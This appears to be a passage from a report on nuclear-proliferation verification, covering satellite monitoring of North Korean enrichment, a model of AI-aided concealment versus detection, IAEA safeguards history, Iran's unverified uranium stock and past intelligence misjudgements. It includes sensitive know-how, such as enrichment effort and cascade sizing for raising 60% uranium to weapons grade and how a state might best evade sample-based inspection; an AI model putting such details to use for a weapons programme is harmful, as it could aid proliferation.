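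The best protection against false claims is to ask a source for something that others can check, such as which room held Iraq's nuclear records. If a claim this precise is false, others can quickly disprove it. Claims about leaders' intentions, or about a site that nobody can visit, are much harder to test, and agencies may judge them by how well they fit what they already believe.

### Watching North Korea from outside

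North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Since then the agency has followed the country's nuclear work mainly through satellite images and open sources. North Korea does not hide that it has the bomb, but outsiders have had to work out where it enriches uranium and how much it produces.

Outsiders first saw North Korea's centrifuges because the country chose to show them. In November 2010 it took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and his colleagues through a hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. North Korean engineers said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges. Satellite pictures had not revealed them because North Korea had installed them in an existing building.

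North Korea is now believed to enrich uranium at Yongbyon, at Kangson near the capital, and at Kusong, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North had four enrichment plants running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

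Analysts recognised the most recent plant at Yongbyon by comparing it with one they already knew. North Korea began work on it in mid-December 2024 and had largely finished the outside by early June 2025, according to satellite analysis by CSIS, an American think tank. That month the IAEA noted that its size and features resembled those of the Kangson plant. *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, makes the same comparison. Analysts looking for a country's first plant have no earlier one there to compare it with.

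On 3 June 2026 Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, toured a new enrichment plant. State media published photographs but withheld the location, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. In a September report, the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant by comparing the photographs with satellite images taken during construction. The plant had two floors and room for up to 28 cascades. The agency also saw signs that enrichment had begun in January in an annex at Kangson, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

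In November Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, announced a further extension, this time to the original Yongbyon plant. North Korea had started building it in mid-September and finished the outside by late October. Zwirko (2026) writes in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* that NK Pro, a specialist news service, had reported the upgrades in September. A determined outsider can therefore spot new construction within weeks.

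Outsiders cannot tell with the same confidence what the centrifuges are doing. The IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade in the new plant held, how well they performed or how much they ran, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). Experts cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) estimated about 4,600 centrifuges and 100–200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. VERTIC estimated more than 9,000 centrifuges and about 160 kg, according to Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea’s largest nuclear expansion yet*.

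The totals agree more closely than the assumptions behind them. At 240 SWU per kilogram, VERTIC's figures imply that each machine produces about 4 SWU a year, while the other pair of figures implies at least 5 and perhaps 10. One possible explanation is that VERTIC counted 28 cascades on each floor and the other expert counted 28 in the whole building.

The figure of 4 SWU has some independent support. Arms Control Wonk's *a new enrichment plant at yongbyon* reports that North Korean scientists have claimed it, and that it fits both the look of the machines and customs data on parts the country imported in the early 2000s. The same analysis estimates that Kangson has 3,936 centrifuges and produces about 70 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. At 50 kWh per SWU, those machines would draw about 90 kW to produce enough uranium for two or three bombs a year.

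Reactors are easier to follow. In 2025 the IAEA judged that Yongbyon's experimental light-water reactor had run until early August and then probably shut down. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) found that the lack of water discharge in satellite images was consistent with this. By November 2026, Grossi had reported that the reactor had been operating since April and that an older, plutonium-producing reactor was probably in its seventh run, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

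North Korea is a fairly easy case for outside observers. It wants other countries to accept it as a nuclear power, so it gains from publishing pictures of its centrifuges and may gain from exaggerating its plants' output. A state trying to keep its programme secret would publish nothing, and analysts could study only the roofs of its plants.

### Allison and Herzog's race between hiding and finding

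New technology helps both those hiding a weapons programme and those looking for one. 3D printers might make centrifuge parts without suspicious orders, and AI might replace some of the experts a programme needs. AI can also search satellite images and trade records, and thermal sensors are improving. Allison and Herzog argue that concealment and detection advance at different rhythms. Companies keep improving the tools that a secret programme could use, because those tools sell for other purposes. Governments tend to improve detection in jumps after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme in 1991.

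The model gives each side a score, with hiding starting at 20 and detection at 50. The gap is the hiding score minus the detection score. The hiding score follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120, so after t years it is 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)), where g sets the speed of growth. With ordinary investment, detection gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. With a "moonshot", a large early investment programme, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

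The chance of detecting a programme is 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)). It is 55% when the scores are equal and never falls below 10%, because some trace always remains. The moonshot uses 0.6 instead of 0.4, which makes the curve steeper. States start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. In an "opportunistic" version, the rate can rise to four times that once hiding is far ahead.

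The three scenarios differ in how fast hiding improves, and the percentages give the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years.

| Scenario | Initial doubling time | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Opportunistic, ordinary | Opportunistic, moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
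| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the slowest scenario, AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, a level the best models have since passed. In the fastest scenario, the moonshot barely helps unless it also discourages new attempts. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would do better to control the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

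That conclusion depends heavily on the ceilings. Hiding can reach 120, but detection stops at 82 even with the moonshot, so rapid growth guarantees that hiding overtakes detection and keeps the chance of detection at its 10% minimum for most of the decade. A higher ceiling for detection, or a lower one for hiding, could reverse the result. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast, and they tested other values. They also write that raising the minimum from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their equation the risk would fall by only about 6%, because the share of programmes missed would drop from 90% to 85%.

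The starting point also looks too favourable to detection. With a gap of −30, the formula makes discovery practically certain today, which seems implausible given how few signs a centrifuge plant gives off. Allison and Herzog based the curve on the IAEA's goal of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. That goal applies to material missing from declared stocks, so it is a poor guide to the chance of finding an undeclared site. They also checked the rate of attempts against the secret programmes uncovered since 1991, which cannot include any still hidden.

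Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who doubts that states will find new technologies easy to use in nuclear programmes, since complex equipment and weak institutions have held many back before. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is already widespread and can supply some of the missing know-how. AI cannot remove the need for tons of uranium or a hall of centrifuges, but if it let 30 people do the work of 300, far fewer people could reveal the programme.

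## Inspection after Iraq, and what it still misses

An inspector inside a building can find uranium that no satellite or distant air sampler would detect, but it is hard to know which building to enter. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors seldom faced this problem because they visited only places the state had declared.

### Correctness and completeness

A state's declaration is incorrect if the material at a declared site differs from what the state reported. It is incomplete if the state left out material or sites. The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, required the IAEA to ensure that safeguards covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In practice, inspectors checked whether declarations were correct but largely trusted that they were complete.

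Inspectors worked like auditors. They took the opening stock, added what had arrived, subtracted what had left, and compared the result with what was there. Seals and cameras covered the time between visits. When a store held too many containers to measure them all, inspectors measured a random sample.

Suppose a store has N containers, the state has falsified d of them, and inspectors check n. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Inspectors miss the cheating only if every container they choose is genuine, so their chance of finding at least one false container is:

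1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose 10 of 100 containers are false and inspectors check 20. The chance that the first one they check is genuine is 90/100. If it is, the chance that the second is also genuine is 89/99, and so on down to 71/81 for the twentieth. Multiplying these 20 fractions gives a 9.5% chance that every container checked is genuine, so the inspectors have a 90.5% chance of catching the state.

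| False containers out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one by checking 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |

A state therefore does better to empty a few containers than to falsify many. But an empty container is easier to recognise than one with 2% missing, which may pass as a measurement error. The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a false container when they check it. If they recognise one only half the time, their chance of detecting the diversion in the example falls from 90% to about two-thirds. To reduce this problem, inspectors run quick tests on many containers and precise ones on a few.

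Now suppose the state keeps its secret material in a building it never declared. All 100 containers in the declared store are genuine, so d is zero and the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0, even if inspectors check every container.

Governments had reasons to accept such a limited system. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that negotiators wanted effective checks but also wanted to protect commercial secrets, hold down costs and respect sovereignty. The inspectors' findings in Iraq in 1991 shifted that balance.

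### New rules and new evidence

In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection at an undeclared site. The Board also changed when states must report new plants. Until then a state normally had to hand over a plant's design 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build almost the whole plant in secret. Under the new rule, called modified Code 3.1, a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

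Particle sampling became routine from 1996. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it to a laboratory, where analysts look for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Such a particle weighs a few trillionths of a gram but holds some ten billion uranium atoms, enough for analysts to measure the share of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235. If a particle contains 40%, somebody either enriched uranium in that room or brought in equipment that had touched enriched uranium elsewhere. Dust gets into cracks and air ducts, so a state can seldom be sure it has removed all of it.

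Samples had already exposed a false declaration by North Korea in 1992. The country had told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separation in three different years. Inspectors then knew that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not tell how much plutonium was missing.

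The United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two places at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. Samples of the waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and within weeks it announced that it would leave the NPT.

The IAEA has been wary of using that power ever since. It did not use it against Syria, where Israel bombed a building in the desert in September 2007. The agency learned only afterwards what the building might have been. Syria let inspectors in once, in 2008, and they found uranium particles. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared, but Syria still refused a return visit.

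The IAEA has no spies, so it depends on governments for much of its information about undeclared sites. According to Baker, the IAEA usually receives tips volunteered by national intelligence agencies, compares them with its own limited information, and then sends inspectors to investigate the suspect site. Since the 1990s the agency has also bought commercial satellite images, which let it check some tips itself. A government that offers a tip may hold back the best evidence to protect a source.

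### The Additional Protocol

The largest reform came in May 1997, when the board approved a model for an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol.

| | Standard agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, centrifuge factories, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment |
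| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities; elsewhere only by special inspection | Also any building on a nuclear site, and other places in the country to take samples or settle a question |
| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting |

Under these rules, Iraq in 1989 would have had to list every building at Tuwaitha, including the one with the experimental separators, and inspectors could have visited that building with two hours' notice. Tarmiya would have been much safer from detection because it was not part of any declared site. Inspectors could have gone there with a day's notice, but only if someone had first given them a reason to.

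The protocol does not let inspectors move freely or visit places mechanically or systematically. If a state cannot let them into a location away from its nuclear sites, it may offer samples from nearby instead. Inspectors could sample the air over wide areas only after the board approves the method, and the calculations for centrifuge plants give the board little reason to approve it. Weapon design is even harder to inspect, because much of it needs no nuclear material.

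The Additional Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have one in force, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt had not signed one by mid-2025. Brazil wants to protect its centrifuge designs and argues that the nuclear-armed states should disarm first, while Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the NPT. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other through a joint agency, so refusing the protocol is poor evidence of a secret programme. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, applying its terms voluntarily until February 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021.

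Baker finds that the standard agreement alone repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, whereas the agreement and protocol together have had no known major failure. This is encouraging, though the record again leaves out undiscovered failures. States also choose whether to accept the protocol, and a state that plans to cheat has good reason to refuse. The record is probably better partly because inspections are stronger and partly because the states that accept the protocol are more honest.

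When a country has both agreements in force, the IAEA can conclude that it has found no sign of undeclared material anywhere in that country. In recent years it has reached that conclusion for only a little over half of the eligible states, and it is still checking the others.

### What South Africa had to show

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear bombs and then given them up. It had finished dismantling them by the time its safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991, and the following month it declared its nuclear material without mentioning the bombs. The IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete, which it had little experience of doing.

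President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons on 24 March 1993. South Africa then let inspectors visit any site they asked to see, within reason, and talk to people who had worked on the programme. Weapons specialists joined the inspection team. They examined the workshops and compared the records of dismantling with the highly enriched uranium that South Africa had recovered. South Africa had dug two deep shafts in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests, and inspectors watched workers fill them so that nobody could use them.

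Inspectors could count the recovered uranium fairly easily, but they also had to show that the enrichment plant had never made more than South Africa declared. All the uranium-235 that enters a plant must leave in either the product or the waste, so a gap between the amounts entering and leaving would suggest hidden production. Inspectors could not determine the total more closely than about 25 kg, partly because of small measurement errors. If a plant leaves 250 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the waste's average uranium-235 content produces an uncertainty that large.

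The government had also destroyed the weapon designs and many other papers before the announcement. It had good reason to, since the designs could have helped others build a bomb, but inspectors lost evidence they would have liked to check. Although they found nothing missing, the IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion about the whole country until 2010, nineteen years after the first declaration.

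South Africa did not want to keep a bomb and had much to gain from being believed. If verification took that long there, a state that answers only some of the inspectors' questions can delay a conclusion almost indefinitely.

### Iran's sites, and who found them

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw a small, nearly finished pilot plant beside halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran had put no nuclear material there and still followed the old 180-day rule, so it did not yet have to declare the plant.

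Inspectors found the breach at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said it had developed its centrifuges without using uranium, which seemed unlikely for machines it was about to install in such numbers. It kept inspectors from taking samples at the workshop until August 2003, by which time it had refurbished the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

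Particle sampling had caught Iran in one lie, but it also backed up Iran's explanation of the highly enriched particles, which looked worse. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand parts bought abroad, while some governments suspected a secret Iranian plant. When Pakistan later let the IAEA examine similar parts, the results largely supported Iran's account.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, under a mountain near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. Iran had probably learned that the plant was no longer secret. It argued that it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007 and owed no earlier notice, but the IAEA did not accept that a state could drop the new rule on its own. Commercial satellite images turned out to show construction at the site from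 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, though not its purpose.

In December 2015 the IAEA closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work after concluding that a coordinated effort had ended in 2003. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about 55,000 pages and 183 discs of records from that effort. Iran called the archive a fabrication. Israel was hostile to Iran and had reason to exaggerate, so the IAEA needed its own evidence.

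In 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, named a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, where he said Iran had kept nuclear equipment. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took samples there in February 2019, the equipment had gone, but they found particles of processed uranium. Iran refused them entry to two more sites for months before giving way in 2020, and they found uranium at both. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) traces the agency's renewed questions about undeclared material to its review of the evidence in 2018 and 2019.

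An exile group exposed Natanz, three governments exposed Fordow, and Israel found the papers that led to the later sites. Inspectors found none of these sites first, but they were much better at checking what others had told them. They also had one advantage over the spies, because they could still detect uranium dust well over a decade after the work that left it had apparently stopped, around 2003. The dust showed them that uranium had once been in a room, but not where the rest went. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to explain the material and activities at the later, undeclared sites.

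### The bombed sites and the missing stock

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June 2025, and they ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped all inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month (IAEA, 2025).

Inspectors have never regained normal access. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. By February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*.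 On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), a report to its board, is the best public account of what inspectors lost sight of. It estimates how much enriched uranium gas Iran held on 13 June 2025. The last column below multiplies each amount by its highest possible enrichment.

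| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235 in it, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% matters most. It contains up to 264.5 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), or 10.6 significant quantities at 25 kg each. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock and estimated the other 8 kg. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Grossi, the IAEA's head, has warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has ever enriched uranium to this level. Inspectors would normally check such material every month.

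Very little enrichment remains. Going from 60% to 90%, with the waste at 20%, takes about 60 SWU for one significant quantity, compared with some 6,700 SWU from natural uranium. A single cascade of 170 centrifuges, each doing 4 SWU a year (the figure for North Korea's machines), would need about a month. It would draw roughly 4 kW, about as much as an electric cooker. The whole stock would yield around nine significant quantities this way, because some uranium-235 stays in the waste.

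That calculation assumes that Iran can reach the uranium and has a working cascade. Iran probably still has the uranium, since the 60% stock likely survived the strikes of June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The centrifuges are harder to assess because Iran has kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the IAEA cannot say how many machines Iran has. Bombing can destroy the halls that inspectors knew about, but the count of spare machines was already four years out of date when the strikes began.

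Before the bombing, Iran stored some of its uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In early February 2026, the IAEA saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly coming and going around the entrance, and it asked to check the stock. Iran replied that the complex had been attacked. The vehicles might have been there to move uranium, clear rubble or protect the entrance from another raid, and one visit would probably show which. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) describes similar unexplained work elsewhere.

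### The plant at Isfahan

The enrichment plant that Iran declared on the day of the board's finding, just before the bombing, may be in the same complex. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the tunnels, though a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the plant's design first, if necessary at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Reuters confirmed that by November Iran had shown inspectors neither the plant nor its design.

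Modified Code 3.1 is meant to prevent this situation. Had Iran applied it, Iran would have reported the plant when it decided to build it, and inspectors could have followed the construction. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, and the IAEA notes that it is the only state with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply it. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant, too, had been attacked. The IAEA cannot confirm this because it does not know where the plant is.

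Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September 2026 that giving inspectors safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran could also reasonably fear that anything inspectors learned about the location of its uranium would help somebody target it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Rubble and danger at the sites do not explain why Iran withheld the plans, which inspectors could have read in an office in Tehran. Fear of another attack explains it better, but so would a wish to hide the plant.

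The IAEA's statute required the board to report its finding of Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the board put this off at meeting after meeting, hoping that Iran would cooperate. The four Western governments set out these delays in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), and added that Iran had allowed no inspections between June and September 2026. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action by the Council.

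Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi appealed to the Security Council in person in October. The only inspections that autumn were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, where inspectors could learn nothing about the uranium enriched to 60%. Cooperation at Bushehr was normal enough for the agency and Iran to arrange equipment for checking spent fuel before Iran moves it to a new store in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

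Iran could lawfully end even these visits by withdrawing from the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, after which the safeguards agreement would lapse. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November. On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to Iranian state-run Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

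If inspectors return, they will face a much harder version of South Africa's accounting problem. Some of the uranium may lie under collapsed tunnels, some may have leaked from broken equipment, and Iran could blame the bombing for any shortfall. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of the 60% uranium, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the stock before they could rule out that Iran had kept enough for a bomb.

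## Why analysts misjudge the evidence they have

Analysts can misread good evidence from inspectors and satellites. The failures over Iraq in 1991 and India in 1998 are poor guides to how often this happens, because governments seldom hold an inquiry into an estimate that proved right.

### How often the estimates are right

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence followed foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He spent several years in government archives and filed requests to declassify documents. He reports in a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong half the time.

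Since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have underestimated nuclear weapons programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated them, so the American overestimate of Iraq in 2002–2003 was unusual. Agencies did worst on large, complex programmes, particularly those that also produced nuclear power, and collecting more information did not seem to make up for the difficulty. They also did worse on programmes that imported a lot, although foreign purchases should be easier to track than domestic work. Britain and the United States watched A. Q. Khan buy equipment abroad for Pakistan's programme but still underestimated the programme. Estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter.

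The political scientist Alexander Montgomery and a colleague, Mount, reached almost the opposite result. Their conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to build nuclear weapons. They conclude that the United States overestimated these programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery found overestimates in nine of 16 countries in a later count. Montgomery mainly blames policy, arguing that estimates of a country's weapons work tend to become more alarming when Washington takes a harder line on that country.

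Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Bollfrass scored estimates, while Montgomery and Mount scored countries. An agency that writes 20 reports on a country and gets one badly wrong scores 95% by the first method, but may have failed by the second. Montgomery and Mount also left out countries that never tried to build a bomb, for which "no" was often an easy answer. Abbot Smith, who helped write the CIA's national estimates, argued in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that even a score of 95% would be little to boast about because most of the judgments were too simple, and compared it to a top baseball team's batting average against amateurs.

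The two studies also disagree about particular countries. Montgomery counted North Korea as an overestimate, while Bollfrass counts it as an underestimate. Montgomery did so partly because he doubted American claims in the early 2000s that North Korea had a substantial enrichment programme. The centrifuges that North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker in 2010 made those claims much more credible.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, applied a narrower test to nearly 200 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries intended to get nuclear weapons. He counted a judgment as correct if it gave better than even odds to something that happened, or worse than even odds to something that did not. Close to 80% were correct. The figure falls to 75% with another scholar's list of which countries sought the bomb, and rises to 83% if only judgments about outcomes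 count. Miller left out another 54 judgments because words such as "might" made them impossible to score.

The figures in his *Online Appendix* show a large change that the average hides. The third row below gives the score of an imaginary analyst who always answered that a country would not seek the bomb.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
| Correct if the answer were always "no" | 58% | 64% |
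| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Missed programmes | 4 | 13 |

In the late 1950s, American analysts did worse than the imaginary analyst, mostly because they expected too many countries to want the bomb. By the 1960s they were much better, and most of their remaining errors were misses. Bollfrass found the same direction of error since the 1960s, though the imbalance here is far smaller than ten to one.

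### The Soviet bomb of 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The American system for detecting nuclear tests had already raised 111 alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. The dust triggered the 112th alert, and it came from the first Soviet atomic bomb, which had exploded in Kazakhstan on 29 August.

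The detection system worked, but the forecasts had been badly wrong. The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the new CIA in 1947, had spent almost three years predicting the date of the first Soviet bomb.

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 |
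| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949, five days before the test | The same |
| 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test | Most probably mid-1953 |

Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the CIA's estimates became more precise and less accurate. Its Office of Reports and Estimates issued the last one three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

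Even the size of this failure was disputed. In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months", apparently counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimates. The committee's chairman then read out the "most probable" date, which made the error almost four years. One senator called the estimate a "very bad mis-estimate", according to the hearing record published by Burr (2009).

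### Expecting others to do it our way

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. He knew how much industry his own project had required, and American industrialists told him that the Soviet Union had nothing like it. One DuPont official, remembering trouble with an ammonia plant in Moscow, said the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls this a classic case of mirror-imaging, or assuming that others will do things as we would.

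Groves was also selective about what he heard. In June 1945 DuPont's president told a government committee that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one, if it had the basic plans. Soviet spies had supplied a good deal of information about the American project, and the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb four years later. Yet according to Houghton, Groves grew more confident in his own forecast as he listened to the industrialists.

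ORE relied on the American timetable too. It knew that a small American reactor had first run in December 1942 and the first American bomb had exploded in July 1945, so it looked for signs of how far the Soviet Union had got on the same path. But Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb would work, and they had German experts, published American reports and stolen secrets to help them. In 1950 ORE still did not believe that espionage had helped them at all.

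Analysts can also be misled by the opposite assumption, that a rival must be hiding something formidable. During the Second World War, American officials noticed that German physicists were publishing work that the United States would have censored. Groves's team suspected a trick to make Germany look harmless, when Germany had no serious bomb project. Joshua Rovner, who gives this example in a collection of reviews by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues in *Book Review Roundtable*, thinks the mistake was reasonable, because missing a German bomb would have been disastrous and a false alarm would have done little harm in wartime. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes how American analysts later leaned towards the worst plausible case when they estimated Soviet forces, for similar reasons. They believed that an overestimate would only lead the United States to prepare more than it needed to.

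### Holding on to an early estimate

The forecast of 1953 depended heavily on assumptions about Soviet uranium supplies. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the country had little of its own. Analysts concluded that a shortage of uranium would hold the programme back, whatever help it got from German scientists.

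In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told Western intelligence that the plant was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made only 3–5 tons a year. The only known use for calcium that pure on this scale was turning uranium ore into metal. That summer a source produced shipping papers for three rail cars bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were making uranium metal. Wartime aerial photographs of the factory backed up the production figures.

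The calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947, ORE's scientists worked out that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because they thought the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a project of that size. Yet by their own figures, it had enough to keep up that rate for more than three years. The Soviet Union was also already mining deposits in the Urals that the scientists did not know about.

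The analysts had found that two pieces of evidence contradicted each other, and they trusted the older one. Steury suggests that, as scientists, they may have preferred geological data to reports from spies. But the engineer was reporting what left his factory every day, while the geological data did not include uranium the Soviet Union had found since the war. The analysts would have done better to ask why anyone would order so much calcium without enough uranium to use it on.

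In August 1964 photographs showed that a Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nor would be ready in about two months. The CIA expected China to use plutonium from a small reactor, which could not supply enough until mid-1965, according to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*. To explain the mismatch, the CIA speculated that the Soviet Union might have supplied more material. China tested its bomb in October, using uranium from the Lanzhou plant, which analysts had not expected to be running yet.

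### Low priority and divided agencies

ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade and the chance of a communist election victory in Italy. They also judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Historians have since vindicated that judgment, but Steury thinks it may have made the bomb seem less urgent.

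A few months before the Soviet test, a committee investigating ORE had criticised its "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence. Houghton develops this complaint in *The Nuclear Spies* (2019), which compares the failure of 1949 with the wartime effort against Germany, when Groves controlled both nuclear intelligence and the American bomb project. Groves sent teams of scientists and soldiers, known as the Alsos Mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The government broke up this organisation after the war, and Houghton argues that the scattered agencies that followed could not do the same job.

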